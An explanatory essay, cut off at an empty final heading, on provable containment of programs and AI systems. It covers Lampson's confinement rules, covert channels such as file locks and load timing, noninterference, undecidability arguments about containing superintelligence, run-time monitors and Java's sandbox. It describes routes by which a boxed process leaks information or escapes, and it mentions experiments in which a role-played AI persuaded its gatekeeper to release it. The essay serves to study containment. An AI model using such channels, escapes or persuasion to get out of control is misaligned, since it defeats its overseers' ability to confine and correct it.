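# Can a sandbox be provably inescapable and still let the program inside affect the world?

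## The dilemma, and Lampson's confined program of 1973

A sandbox is the software and hardware that run a program while limiting what it can read, change or send. Web browsers use one for the code that comes with a page, phones use one for each app, and laboratories use them to test AI systems that might attack a network or copy themselves to another machine. The *boxed process* is whatever runs inside, whether a program, an AI system, or an agent (an AI system that acts through tools such as a command line). Sandboxes have security holes, which engineers mostly find and patch one at a time. Some researchers instead write down what the sandbox must guarantee, then prove mathematically that the guarantee holds for every program that could run inside.

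A sandboxed process that can affect nothing outside its sandbox is useless, since its operators could switch it off and lose nothing. If it can affect something outside, it can also do harm by the same route. For example, an AI system that designs medicines must eventually hand over a design, and someone then makes the molecule. This dilemma exists before any engineering, and whether a proof can get around it depends on exactly what the proof establishes.

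### What a containment theorem claims

Stripped of detail, a proof of containment establishes a statement of this form:

$$\text{for every program } P:\quad \text{if } A \text{ holds, then } \mathrm{Effects}(S, P) \subseteq E$$

Here $S$ is the sandbox, $A$ is a list of assumptions, and $E$ is the set of outside effects that the designer allows. The statement is strong because it covers every program $P$, so whoever proves it can reason about $S$ alone, without working out what $P$ does, how clever it is, or what its author intended.

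The designer fixes $E$ by declaring an *interface*, which is the set of inputs, outputs and calls through which the boxed process may interact with the outside. A *permitted channel* is any route of influence that the interface deliberately allows. A *covert channel* is a route that carries information unintentionally, such as the timing of a resource that two programs share. An *escape* is an effect on the outside that does not pass through the interface as specified, so an effect through a permitted channel is never an escape, however bad it is.

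A sandbox's *specification* is the formal statement of what it must guarantee, and a proof shows only that this statement holds. The designer can always make the theorem easy to prove by choosing $E$ badly. If $E$ contains every possible effect, the theorem is true of any machine, including one with no sandbox, and if $E$ is empty, a machine that does nothing satisfies it.

The assumptions $A$ typically include that the processor carries out instructions as its manual describes and that the compiler translated the sandbox's code faithfully. Everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold makes up the *trusted computing base* (TCB). NIST's glossary defines it as the totality of protection mechanisms in a system, hardware, firmware and software together, that are responsible for enforcing a security policy. For a proved sandbox, it also includes the program that checked the proof.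 A further assumption, *effect exclusivity*, is that every outside effect of the boxed process passes through the verified interface. Without it, even a perfect proof about the interface does not rule out effects that bypass it.

The word "inescapable" runs together three demands that call for quite different evidence.

One claim is that the boxed process has no effect outside the interface. This is a claim about a machine, and a containment theorem can establish it, given $A$.

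Another claim is that the process has no *harmful* effect through the interface. To prove this, someone would have to define harm formally and then model what happens to an output after it leaves the sandbox, including what people do when they read it.

The last is that the process has no physical effect at all. No running computer satisfies this, since it draws power and gives off heat. A thought experiment titled *AI that doesn’t want to get out* comes about as close as possible. It gives an AI system a week and ten thousand cubic metres of space to find a cure for AIDS, with the goal of leaving the world as it would have been had the system spent the week in another universe. Even this has two exceptions, since waste heat may leave, uniformly so that it cannot carry a message, and at the end there is a book with the answer.

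### A box that can only answer yes or no

The toy programming language Brainfuck illustrates the difference between these demands. It has eight one-character commands that work on a tape of cells, each holding a number. Two commands move along the tape, two add or subtract one at the current cell, two mark the start and end of a loop, one reads a character of input and one prints a character. The language is Turing-complete, which means that, given enough tape, it can express any computation that any other programming language can. *From Register Machines to Brainfuck, part 2* (Cactus, 2010) explains the standard way to show this, which is to write a compiler that turns programs for a simple machine already known to be Turing-complete into Brainfuck programs that simulate them.

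Now suppose we replace the read and print commands with two new commands, one that prints "yes" and one that prints "no". Either one ends the run. The operator writes a question on the tape before starting the program.

After any number of steps, a program in this box is either still running and has printed nothing, or has stopped and has printed at most one of the two words. The proof is by induction. The claim is true at the start, when the program has printed nothing. Suppose it is true after $n$ steps. If the program has stopped, there is no next step. If it is still running, the next command is one of eight. Six of them change only the tape, the place on the tape and the place in the program, so the output stays empty. The other two print one word and stop. If the next command is invalid (a loop that never closes, or a move off the end of the tape), the interpreter stops without printing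 anything. In every case the claim is still true after $n+1$ steps. Every program in this language therefore prints "yes", prints "no", or prints nothing, in which case it may run until the operator stops it.

The box limits the program's output but not its computation, and the proof does not depend on which program is inside. Because the language is Turing-complete, the program could in principle be an AI system far more capable than its operators, and the proof would be the same.

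However, the argument depends on how the interpreter is implemented. Suppose a programmer writes it in C, stores the tape as an array and forgets to check for its ends. A program can then step left past the first cell and add ones there, which changes the interpreter's own memory. The induction fails because it assumed that the six commands change only the tape. A proof about the interpreter's design would miss this bug, so the theorem has to be about the code that actually runs.

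$E$ as described also leaks information through timing. The program can choose to answer after a second, after an hour or not at all, and an operator with a clock can tell which. The designer can close most of this leak by releasing whatever the box has printed, or "no answer", at a fixed time. We can then work out how much a reader can learn from the box by counting its possible outputs.

Suppose the sandbox is perfect. A hospital asks the program inside whether a patient should get a new drug, and follows its answer. Nothing escapes, but the program's output determines whether the patient gets the drug. The hospital can't protect itself by asking only questions where a wrong answer does no harm, because the answers would be useless. Suppose it would withhold the drug by default. If giving the drug were never worse than withholding it, the hospital could give it without asking. The answer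 is therefore useful only if the drug helps in some cases and hurts in others, and a false "yes" in one of the harmful cases leaves the patient worse off than if the hospital had never used the program. The same reasoning applies if the hospital would give the drug by default.

So the dilemma holds even for a box that can say only two words. But the argument has two weak points that might offer a way around it. It shows only that some loss is possible, and the loss may be tiny compared with the gain (the hospital might ask only which of two well-tested drugs to use). It also assumes that the hospital cannot independently check the answer.

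### Lampson's customer and service

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973), a three-page paper from Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, describes the problem of confining an untrusted program. A customer wants to run a program that belongs to someone else, which Lampson calls a service. If the service calculates income tax, for example, the customer has to give it private data, which its owner might want.

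Operating systems of the time could already stop the service from reading or changing anything the customer had not granted it. Lampson points out that the service can still harm the customer by failing to do what its owner advertised or by leaking the customer's input to its owner. He knows no general technical remedy for the first problem short of certifying the program, but he notes that the customer can use the wrong outputs as evidence to claim restitution. A leak, however, usually leaves no trace. The confinement problem is to prevent leaks, and Lampson wants to prevent them for every program $P$, just as a containment theorem covers every $P$. Confinement may stop some programs from working, but no confined program should be able to leak.

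He then lists the leaks he can think of, beginning with one that he numbers zero:

- The service has memory. It collects data, waits for its owner to call it, and hands the data over.
- The service writes the data into a permanent file in its owner's directory.
- It creates a temporary file, which one cannot reasonably forbid, and grants its owner access. An owner who checks often enough can read the file before it disappears.
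- It sends a message to a process that its owner controls.
- It encodes the data in the bill. The owner must get a copy of the bill, and a figure such as the amount of computer time used can carry a message. Lampson thinks a restricted form of bill can cut this to a few bits or tens of bits, but that getting to zero takes much more.
- It opens and closes files that it has permission only to read.
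- It changes how hard it works the machine.

Lampson credits the last two to A. G. Fraser of Bell Laboratories, and they are the ones that make the problem hard. To keep files consistent, many systems have a lock that prevents one program from writing to a file while another has it open for reading. If the service holds a file open, the owner's program tries to open the same file, fails, and so receives one bit, although the service has written nothing. Lampson gives a working protocol with three files, one to carry the bit and two to serve as clocks. The sender sets the data file and then its own clock file. The receiver waits for that, reads the bit and sets the other clock file. Both then reset and go on to the next bit.

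The service can also leak information through the system load. It alternates between heavy computation and heavy reading and writing, and a program running at the same time can detect the resulting changes in the machine's speed. Other users add noise, but Lampson observes that techniques from information theory still allow a reliable message to get through, however small the effect on performance, as long as it is not zero.

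Proctor and Neumann (1992), in *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, imagine a channel that carries one bit every thousand seconds and gets a quarter of the bits wrong. A spy who wants the answer to a single yes-or-no question has a first guess after about seventeen minutes, and can reach 99 per cent confidence in around five hours by having the answer repeated. They also point out that a covert channel is typically a side effect of the trusted computing base *working properly*. The lock in Fraser's example has no bug, so proving the file-locking code correct would not close the leak.

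Lampson sorts the routes into three types. Storage channels use anything the operating system keeps that the service can write and someone else can read, including file locks. Legitimate channels are the ones the service is supposed to use, such as the bill. Covert channels, such as the load, were never intended for passing information. (Later authors also call some storage channels covert, which fits the broader sense given above.) He regards storage as the tractable case. If someone wants to write to a file that a confined program is reading, the system can quietly give the confined program a copy, so the writer learns nothing from the attempt. The difficulty is finding every kind of storage the system has.

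Lampson's rules of confinement first require that the program remember nothing from one call to the next. Given that, one rule is enough, which he calls *total isolation*: "A confined program shall make no calls on any other program." Lampson counts any transfer of control that the program causes as a call.

Lampson immediately calls the rule quite impractical. Opening a file is a request to the supervisor, the core of the operating system, and the file-lock example shows that even an innocent-looking request can leak information. The rule therefore has to ban requests to the supervisor. The system-load example shows that banning explicit requests is not enough, because a program also invokes the supervisor implicitly whenever it reads input, uses memory that the system has moved to disk, or reaches the end of its slice of processor time. No program on a shared computer avoids all of these.

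Giving up sharing can bring a system close to total isolation. Proctor and Neumann describe a system with a separate computer for each level of secrecy and no wire between them, a design that rules out covert channels. People have to carry data from one machine to another and retype it, and nothing that spans two machines can run automatically. Proctor and Neumann judge this too inconvenient, slow or expensive for many uses, and warn that complicated manual procedures introduce other leaks.

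Lampson's second rule, *transitivity*, relaxes the ban by letting a confined program call another program if the system confines that one too or the customer trusts it. The customer has to trust the supervisor, because nothing above it can confine it. This is an early form of the trusted computing base. Lampson acknowledges that this trust is the customer's *belief* that the supervisor will not leak information or help others leak it.

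To make that belief reasonable, two more rules govern the legitimate and covert channels. *Masking* requires that the caller determine everything the confined program feeds into these channels. Lampson admits that letting a customer set his own bill seems absurd, but the service can refuse the job, and industry routinely buys things this way. The vendor publishes its terms, and the buyer works out the price and sends a purchase order. *Enforcement* requires the supervisor to make the program's behaviour on covert channels match what the caller specified, for instance by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk accesses. Lampson calls this conceptually straightforward but says it may take a lot of computing resources. A customer who can accept some leakage may prefer to cap its rate.

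The US Defense Department later included such caps in the Orange Book, its criteria for evaluating secure systems. From class B2 upwards, the book required designers to avoid covert storage channels faster than one bit per second, and it extended the limits to timing channels only from class B3. Proctor and Neumann think this is mostly a mistake, because a slow leak only delays the loss of a secret. They accept slow channels where the data goes out of date before it leaks. That seems right to me for secrets in general, and it also suggests that a cap is more useful when leaking a few bits is harmless than when a single bit is enough to do harm.

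Lampson presents this as a plausibility argument rather than a proof. In it he treats his list of leaks as complete, but he concedes that there is "not likely to be any rigorous way of identifying every channel" in a system of even moderate complexity.

Lampson's problem also differs from boxing a dangerous AI system in how it treats the caller. His rules guard every route out of the service except the one back to its caller, because the caller is the party they protect and is meant to receive the output. With a dangerous AI system, the output can also harm the caller, since the operators read the answer, run the code or build the design. This danger falls under the problem Lampson set aside, that of a service that does not do what its owner advertised. His consolation about evidence and restitution is also weaker here, because a harmful output may look correct until someone has acted on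 it.

Masking the output channel as well would leave the caller no reason to run the program, because a caller who determines the output in advance already knows it.

### Noninterference

Lampson's rules describe mechanisms. In *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982), Goguen and Meseguer of SRI International define what such mechanisms are supposed to achieve. They model a computer as a machine with sets of states, users and commands. A user may be a person or a process. When a user gives a command, the machine moves to a new state, and in each state each user sees some output. A history $w$ is a sequence of pairs, each consisting of a user and the command that user gave.

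Let $G$ be the group of users whose influence one wants to rule out. The purge function deletes from a history every command that a member of $G$ gave and leaves the rest in order. Write $\mathrm{view}_u(w)$ for what user $u$ sees after the history $w$. Then $G$ does not interfere with another group $G'$ exactly when

$$\mathrm{view}_u(w) = \mathrm{view}_u(\mathrm{purge}_G(w)) \quad \text{for every history } w \text{ and every } u \text{ in } G'$$

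In words, the members of $G'$ see just what they would have seen if the members of $G$ had never touched the machine.

Two users, Ann and Bob, share a disk of ten blocks. The only command is "store", which gives a free block to the user who issues it, or does nothing if the disk is full. Bob sees only how many blocks he holds. Suppose Ann stores ten times and then Bob stores once. The disk is full, so Bob sees 0. If we purge Ann's commands, Bob stores once on an empty disk and sees 1. The two views differ, so Ann interferes with Bob. Although she cannot read his files, write to them or send him a message, she can signal to him by filling the disk or leaving it empty.

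The repair is to give Ann and Bob five blocks each. The proof that it works compares the full history with the purged one, step by step. Bob starts with no blocks in either. Ann's commands run only in the full history and change her count but not his. Bob's commands run in both, and since their results depend only on how many blocks he already has, his counts stay equal. By induction they are equal at the end of every history, so noninterference holds. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, proves the general version, the unwinding theorem. It reduces a claim about all histories to three checks on single steps: a user's output depends only on that user's view of the state, commands from those who must not interfere leave that view unchanged, and two states that look alike to the user still look alike after the same command runs in both. With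 the repair, Ann can no longer use Bob's idle blocks. Proctor and Neumann accept this loss of efficiency and recommend this kind of fixed division to keep one user from interfering with another.

Noninterference differs in kind from the theorem about the yes/no box, which an observer could refute with a single run by catching the box printing a third word. Noninterference compares a run that happened with one that did not. The Purdue University computer science lecture slides *Non-interference and Non-deducibility* conclude that a monitor that watches one execution and blocks illegal actions cannot enforce it, and that enforcement requires analysing the program's behaviour across different inputs. The survey *Mathematical Models of Computer Security* adds that when engineers refine a design step by step into code, "never does this" properties survive well, but security properties tend not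 to. Goguen and Meseguer therefore ask for verification of the code as well as the design.

To apply the definition to a sandbox, let $G$ be the boxed process and $G'$ be everyone else. Goguen and Meseguer call $G$ invisible if it satisfies the definition. Suppose that the operator of the yes/no box asks a question and sees "yes". If the boxed process's commands were purged, the operator would see the question with no answer. The two views differ, so the box fails. The same is true of any useful sandbox, because an output is of use to the operator only if it differs from what the operator would have seen without the boxed process, and any such difference violates the definition. If a sandbox satisfies strict noninterference towards everyone, the operator would therefore see no change if it were emptied. The definition also makes no exception for small violations, so a sandbox fails even if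 the process sends only one bit, once.

The same problem arises in ordinary systems, such as the password check described in the Purdue slides. Rejecting a wrong guess reveals a little about the secret password, because it rules out one candidate. A login screen that satisfied strict noninterference would therefore have to respond the same way to right and wrong guesses. Real systems need some way to declare that certain information may get out.

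One exception is to leave the caller out of $G'$, so that the boxed process may influence its caller and nobody else. This is close to Lampson's confinement. Goguen and Meseguer offer a finer exception, in which the purge leaves a chosen set of commands in place. For the yes/no box, these would be the two printing commands. The equation then holds whichever of the two words the process prints.

Other ways of weakening the definition have proved unsafe. David Sutherland's nondeducibility requires only that an observer can never rule out any value of the secret with certainty. The Purdue slides describe a system in which a low-ranking user asks for a letter of a secret file and gets the right letter 99.9 per cent of the time and a random one otherwise. This system satisfies nondeducibility because the user can never be certain that a letter is right, but the user can still read the whole file.

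Every version of the definition also depends on what counts as a view. Goguen and Meseguer assume that their output function covers all the information the system gives to users, which is the same assumption as effect exclusivity. They note that users can presumably learn things in other ways, which they do not try to describe. A proof of noninterference does not cover the clock, the heat or the power supply if the model omits them. A designer can add them to the view, but according to the Purdue slides, the description of the system then becomes very complex, and stopping the covert channels gets no easier.

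The version that best fits a useful sandbox lets influence flow only through an intermediary. Rushby's example is a device that encrypts messages. Its policy lets data cross from one side to the other only through the encryption unit or through a bypass for the address headers, which the network has to read. Formalising this version took a decade. By Rushby's account, Goguen and Meseguer's first attempt in 1982 was incorrect, as they recognised in their next paper. Haigh and Young then gave the first satisfactory definition, but Rushby argues that their theorem for verifying it was wrong, and he had a computer check the proof of his own theorem.

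In a sandbox for an AI system, the intermediary is the person or program that reads the output before it reaches the world, such as an operator, a filter or a proof checker. A theorem like Rushby's can guarantee that nothing reaches the world without going through the intermediary. Deciding what the intermediary should let through is a separate problem, as Rushby notes of the encryption unit and the bypass.

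## Does computability theory rule containment out?

A containment theorem holds for every program that could run in the sandbox. Computability theory, the study of what programs can and cannot compute, seems to forbid such claims, because no procedure can answer even simple questions correctly about every program. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues use this in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021) to argue that nobody can fully contain a superintelligence, meaning an agent far more intelligent than the most gifted humans. The argument goes back to a 2016 preprint of the same title and got a lot of press attention when a journal published it.

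### The harm-checking procedure

Alfonseca and colleagues split containment into two procedures. The first, $\mathrm{Harm}(R, D)$, takes a program $R$ and its input $D$, which for a superintelligence is the state of the world. It must return "true" if running $R$ on $D$ would harm humans and "false" if not. It must always finish and must not harm anyone while running. The second, $\mathrm{Control}(R, D)$, blocks $R$ if Harm returns "true" and lets it run if Harm returns "false". They assume that harm already has an exact definition in a programming language, which is a large concession to the designer.

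Even so, nobody can write Harm, because it would solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program eventually stops. Turing proved that no procedure can do this. If one could, we could use it to write a program $G$ that takes the text of a program and checks whether that program stops when given its own text. $G$ then loops forever if the answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. Given its own text, $G$ stops if and only if it does not stop, which is a contradiction.

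The proof that Harm cannot exist then goes as follows.

1. Take any program $T$ and any input $I$.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs $T$ on $I$ and then performs an action that harms humans.
3. $T$ harms nobody by itself, because it is a pure computation with no connection to the outside. HaltHarm therefore does harm if $T$ stops. If $T$ runs forever, HaltHarm never reaches its second instruction and does no harm.
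4. Apply Harm to HaltHarm. The answer "true" means that $T$ stops on $I$, and "false" means that it does not.
5. Since this works for every $T$ and $I$, Harm would solve the halting problem, so Harm does not exist.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives an example short enough for a beginner to write. The program checks even numbers from 4 upwards until it finds one that is not the sum of two primes, then performs a forbidden operation. It is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have neither proved nor refuted. There is no counterexample below $4 \times 10^{18}$, so no ordinary test run will reach the forbidden operation, and certifying the program as safe would require proving the conjecture.

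Alfonseca and colleagues extend the result from arbitrary programs to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligence must be able to simulate any program on any input. On that assumption, no procedure can decide in every case whether a superintelligent machine will cause harm, and they conclude that the containment problem is "incomputable".

Rice's theorem (1953) states the general result that every non-trivial semantic property of programs is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can always finish and correctly tell whether a program has it. A property is *semantic* if it depends only on what a program outputs for each input, and *non-trivial* if some programs have it and others lack it. "Never outputs anything harmful" is such a property, given a definition of harm. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as having fewer than a hundred instructions, which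 a procedure can check by counting.

In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) replies that containment is probably not semantic either, because two programs with the same outputs can differ in what they leak while running. One might write a secret into memory and erase it before giving the same answer as the other, and anyone watching the memory would learn the secret. Fox correctly concludes that Rice's theorem leaves open whether containment is decidable. However, the HaltHarm construction does not need Rice's theorem. If its second instruction prints the secret instead, and running $T$ leaks nothing by itself, then a procedure that recognised all contained programs would again solve the halting problem.

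### Restricting a program without predicting it

What the proof excludes is a procedure $H$ that always finishes and satisfies

$$\text{for every } R, D:\quad H(R, D) = \text{true} \iff R \text{ harms humans when run on } D$$

Such a procedure would sort all programs into harmful and harmless ones. A sandbox does not have to sort programs at all.

Consider a monitor that sits between the boxed process and the disk, so that the process can write to a file only by asking the monitor. For each request, the monitor works out where the file really is (following any links in its name) and compares the location with one permitted folder. If the file is inside the folder, the monitor writes to it, and otherwise it refuses. Then

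$$\text{for every program } P:\quad \mathrm{Writes}(P) \subseteq \text{the folder}$$

The proof is an induction like the one for the yes/no box. At the start the process has written nothing, and each step either leaves the disk unchanged or passes the check.

If HaltHarm runs in this sandbox and its harmful action is to overwrite the operator's payroll file, which is outside the folder, the file is safe even if nobody can tell whether $T$ stops. HaltHarm requests the write only if $T$ stops, and the monitor blocks that request whenever it comes. To do so, the monitor only has to compare one file location with another. In the terms of Rice's theorem, the monitor makes the property of never writing outside the folder trivial, because every program that runs under it has that property.

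The impossibility proof relies on isolation. Step 3 assumes that $T$ can run without affecting anyone, and Alfonseca and colleagues require Harm to analyze $R$ without any effect on the external world. They show that no procedure can always decide correctly when to lift the isolation. By their definition, a control strategy must stop a machine from acting when there is reason to predict harm and allow it to act otherwise. A strategy that blocks everything would meet the first requirement but not the second. The folder monitor meets neither, since it blocks harmless writes elsewhere and permits anything inside the folder, but it still meets its own specification for every program.

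*The Two Boundaries* (2026), a preprint on AI governance, applies Rice's theorem to run-time monitors as well, on the grounds that no monitor can determine in general whether an arbitrary program's next action will violate a policy. This is true of predicting the action, but a monitor that receives each request before carrying it out does not need to predict it.

If every program must finish within $N$ steps, whether a program performs a forbidden operation is decidable, since one can run it for $N$ steps in advance and see. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can be much faster than this in the worst case. The proof uses a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of the verdict, so any verdict that arrives before the time limit is wrong. A checker can be faster on every program only if it is sometimes wrong or gives no answer. Programs that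 defeat faster checkers are rare among random ones. In a sample of 2.2 million random programs, about 1.6 per cent were unsafe, and a test of 128 steps caught all of them. But the designer of a sandbox for a capable AI system cannot assume that the program inside is random.

The finite memory of real computers doesn't help the classifier much. A machine with $m$ bits of memory has $2^m$ states, so in principle one can follow it until it repeats a state. Pérez-Acle shows that an always-correct checker needs on the order of $2^m$ steps for some programs. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, likewise argues that no algorithm can certify infallibly, completely and tractably that a highly expressive AI system behaves safely, even over the class of all finite hardware configurations.

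Researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge raise a different objection in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). They point out that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, whereas engineers study particular ones. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. They add that designers could build an AI system that does not run arbitrary subroutines. Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated the first point, and answer that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs, too restricted for a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change. CSER's second point fits today's agents badly, since they routinely write and run code.

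This disagreement matters less for a sandbox than it appears to, because the program to verify is the sandbox itself, which its developers can keep simple and design with the proof in mind. The program inside can be as unrestricted as Alfonseca and colleagues want, as it was in the yes/no box.

### What a run-time monitor can enforce

A monitor that checks requests one at a time cannot enforce every policy a designer might want. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, works out the limits for mechanisms that watch a program's steps and stop it when it is about to violate a policy. Firewalls and most of the protection in operating systems belong to this class. Such a mechanism has access to the run so far, but not to future steps or to other runs that might have happened instead. Any policy it enforces must therefore meet three conditions:

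- The policy judges each run on its own, and a program complies if all its runs do.
- A run that has broken the policy cannot make up for it later, because the program might stop before it gets there.
- Every run that breaks the policy does so after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call policies that meet these conditions *safety properties*, where "safety" means only that some specified bad thing never happens. The folder rule is one. Another, from Schneider, is that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. To enforce that rule, the monitor needs to store only one bit, recording whether a read has occurred. "Every request eventually gets an answer" is not a safety property, because however long a request has waited, the answer may still come.

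A monitor can enforce only safety properties, and not all of them. "Nobody waits more than ten seconds for the printer" is a safety property, but a monitor can't enforce it because stopping the program doesn't stop the clock. It could enforce a limit measured in program steps. The monitor must also receive every relevant step, and the boxed process must be unable to tamper with the monitor. Schneider warns that a system may offer many ways to send a message, some deep inside it, and that a rule about sending covers only those included in the definition of "send". Relying on such a rule therefore again assumes effect exclusivity.

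Noninterference fails the first condition because it compares what an observer sees in different runs. Suppose two programs each read a secret bit and print 0 if the bit is 0. If the bit is 1, the first program still prints 0 but the second prints 1, so only the second one leaks. When the bit is 0, both programs go through exactly the same steps, so a monitor that sees only those steps must treat them alike. Stopping the second program when it is about to print 1 doesn't help, because the missing output then reveals that the bit was 1. More generally, Schneider points out that removing runs can never violate a safety property but can violate a policy about information flow. Clarkson and Schneider later named conditions on a program's whole set of runs *hyperproperties*.

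Telling which programs leak is also harder than telling which ones perform a forbidden operation. Anyone who watches a program for long enough will see any forbidden operation it performs. Pérez-Acle considers a policy that requires a program to publish the same sequence whichever of two secrets it receives. For this policy, no procedure can eventually confirm every program that complies, and none can eventually confirm every program that leaks, because a stalled output looks the same as a slow one.

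A designer can still guarantee noninterference by enforcing a stricter rule that implies it. The rule against sending after reading does this for messages, because the program sends them all before it reads the file, so they cannot depend on the file's contents. As Schneider notes, monitors said to prevent information flow all enforce some stricter policy, and so block harmless behaviour too.

A static restriction applies before the program starts. For instance, a checker can read the program's text and reject any program with an instruction that reads the secret. The outputs of any program that passes do not depend on the secret, and the check takes one pass through the text. The designer can also restrict the machine instead of the program, as with the disk divided into two fixed halves. The proof of noninterference then covers every program without anyone reading its text.

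Crude static rules can reject many compliant programs. Pérez-Acle enumerated every machine of a simple kind with three, four and five states. The rule "never publishes anything" admits 35.3 per cent of the three-state machines that do not leak the secret, but only 10.9 per cent of the five-state ones. For machines that never perform a forbidden operation, the rule "contains no forbidden operation" admits 71.9 per cent with three states and 47.3 per cent with five. Better analyses admit more, but for programs in general no sound analysis admits all the compliant ones.

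### Judging what comes out

Alfonseca and colleagues' argument is much stronger when applied to the effects that a sandbox permits. Suppose the process behind the folder monitor writes a program and leaves it in the folder, and the operators want to run it on their company's servers. Whether it will do harm there is the question that Harm was supposed to answer. The operators can run the program in a second sandbox first, but at some point they want it to affect something, and then they face the same question about whatever comes out of the second sandbox. Containment has moved the judgement from the boxed process to its output, but the judgement is still undecidable.

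Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that, at best, anyone deciding whether a machine is harmful must accept an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". That limit applies to a judge who must give a verdict on every program, which containment does not require. A judge who may turn away undecided cases can avoid ever accepting a harmful program by also rejecting some harmless ones. Such a judge might accept only programs written in a very restricted language, or only programs that come with a checkable proof.

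Pérez-Acle shows that any set of checkable rules that never approves an unsafe program also fails to approve some safe program of about the same length as the rules. This program searches for evidence that the rules approve it and performs the forbidden operation if it finds any. Since the rules never approve an unsafe program, the search never succeeds, and the program is safe. An AI system used as the judge faces a related limit. According to *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025), a system that is accurate and trusted at verifying whether programs enter harmful states cannot also be a human-level reasoner at that task. An operator who needs only one good program may lose little from these limits.

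It is harder to do without a definition of harm. In the impossibility proof, harm is an explicit operation in the programming language, and Pérez-Acle describes the forbidden operation as "a specified event, not a model of harm". Outputs such as a drug design or the word "yes" contain no such operation. When a hospital asks whether a patient should get a new drug, there are only two possible answers, so a table with two rows could label each as harmful or harmless for that patient. The labeling is therefore decidable, but the hospital does not know which labels are correct.

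*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that runs into the same difficulty. It assumes a judge function that takes an input and an output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. The system passes each output of an AI model through the judge and substitutes an approved stock answer whenever the judge returns "false". This guarantees that every output satisfies the judge, provided the model always stops. Ordinary neural networks do, because they perform a fixed number of operations on each input. Like the folder monitor, the filter works without predicting what the model will do. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the main difficulty in practice is defining the judge function.

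Some harmful outputs work by persuading the person who reads them. Fox expects containment to be undecidable even on his own definition, partly because a boxed AI system might talk someone into letting it out. He cites five role-playing experiments in which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky played the AI over text chat. In three of them, he persuaded the human gatekeeper to release him. These experiments are evidence about how people respond to argument and pressure, and have little bearing on computability. Even a machine that solved the halting problem could not work out which sentences would persuade an operator unless it had an exact model of that operator.

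## A restricted Java runtime

The folder monitor works only if every write goes through it and the boxed process cannot alter it. Operating systems rely on the processor to enforce both conditions. Java's designers relied mainly on the language, so that a stranger's program could run in the same process as the code that restrained it.

### How Java ran strangers' programs

A Java compiler translates source code into *bytecode*, a list of simple instructions for an imaginary computer called the Java virtual machine, which a real computer imitates in software. The virtual machine stores data in the fields of *objects*. An object also has methods, which are procedures that other code can call, and its *class* defines both its fields and its methods. Code uses an object through a *reference*, a value that points to it. In the 1990s web pages began to carry small Java programs called applets,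 which the browser downloaded and ran on the reader's computer.

A *class loader* brings each class into the virtual machine and keeps classes from different origins apart, even if they have the same name. An applet therefore cannot replace a system class with its own version.

Before any of a class's bytecode runs, the *bytecode verifier* reads it and works out which type of value, such as "integer" or "reference to an object of class Window", could be in each storage slot at each instruction. The verifier starts from the declared types of a method's arguments and follows the instructions. Where two paths through the code meet, it keeps only what the types on both paths have in common, and if that changes an earlier result, it goes through the following instructions again. This process always ends because the code is finite and each slot's type can only become less specific. The verifier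 rejects the class if any instruction could receive the wrong type, such as an addition applied to a reference. Like other static checks, it also rejects some harmless programs, such as one whose only faulty instruction is on a branch that never runs.

The *Security Manager* was a run-time monitor for the standard library, the ready-made classes that come with Java, some of which open files and network connections. Library methods called it before doing anything sensitive. OpenJDK's *JEP 411* (2021), a proposal from the open-source project that develops Java, recounts its history. In Java 1.0, the Security Manager let code from the user's own machine do anything but refused applets access to files and the network. Java 1.2 replaced this with separate permissions for each body of code. When a program tried to read a file, the Security Manager checked every method in the chain of calls that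 led to the request, and refused if any of them lacked permission. An applet without permission therefore couldn't get a trusted method to read the file for it.

Some library methods have to do things that their callers are not allowed to do. *JEP 486* (Mullan and Buckley, 2024) gives the example of Java's date and time code, which has to read its own time zone file even when the program calling it may not read files. Such methods asserted their own permission, and the Security Manager then did not check their callers' permissions.

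### Why type safety isolates

The yes/no box needed a purpose-built language. In Java a small class can do much the same job:

```java
public final class Answer {
    private final PrintStream out;
    private boolean used = false;

    Answer(PrintStream out) { this.out = out; }

    public void yes() { send("yes"); }
    public void no()  { send("no"); }

    private void send(String word) {
        if (used) return;
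        used = true;
        out.println(word);
    }
}
```

The field `out` refers to an object that can print any text. The field is `private`, so only code inside the class Answer can use it. The operator creates one Answer and passes it to the boxed program along with the question.

The program can obtain a reference by creating an object, copying a reference it already has, reading a field it can access, or receiving one in a method call. No bytecode instruction turns a number into a reference. Let $H_n$ be the set of outside objects that the program can refer to after $n$ steps, excluding the text of the question, which nobody can change. At the start, $H_0 = \{\text{the Answer}\}$. Suppose $H_n = \{\text{the Answer}\}$. Any object the program creates is its own, not an outside object, and copying a reference adds nothing to the set. The Answer's fields are private and its two public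 methods return nothing, so $H_{n+1} = H_n$. The program can therefore affect the outside only through `yes` and `no`, and the field `used` ensures that only the first call prints.

This proof relies on type safety, which means that every operation receives values of the type it expects. If the program could make the virtual machine treat the Answer as an object of another class, with a public field where `out` is, it could read that field and print anything. A single type error of this kind, anywhere in the virtual machine, can let the program escape the sandbox.

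In ordinary Java the proof fails even if type safety holds. The induction assumed that the boxed program starts with one outside object, but an ordinary Java program starts with the whole library. Any code can print through the public variable `System.out`, or create an object for a file by giving the file's name. *Joe-E* (Mettler, Wagner and Close, 2010) calls this *ambient authority*, power that code has without being given a reference. Every Java object also inherits a method that returns a description of its class. This gives access to *reflection*, a part of the library that can inspect classes and switch off the protection of private fields.

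### What a restricted runtime removes

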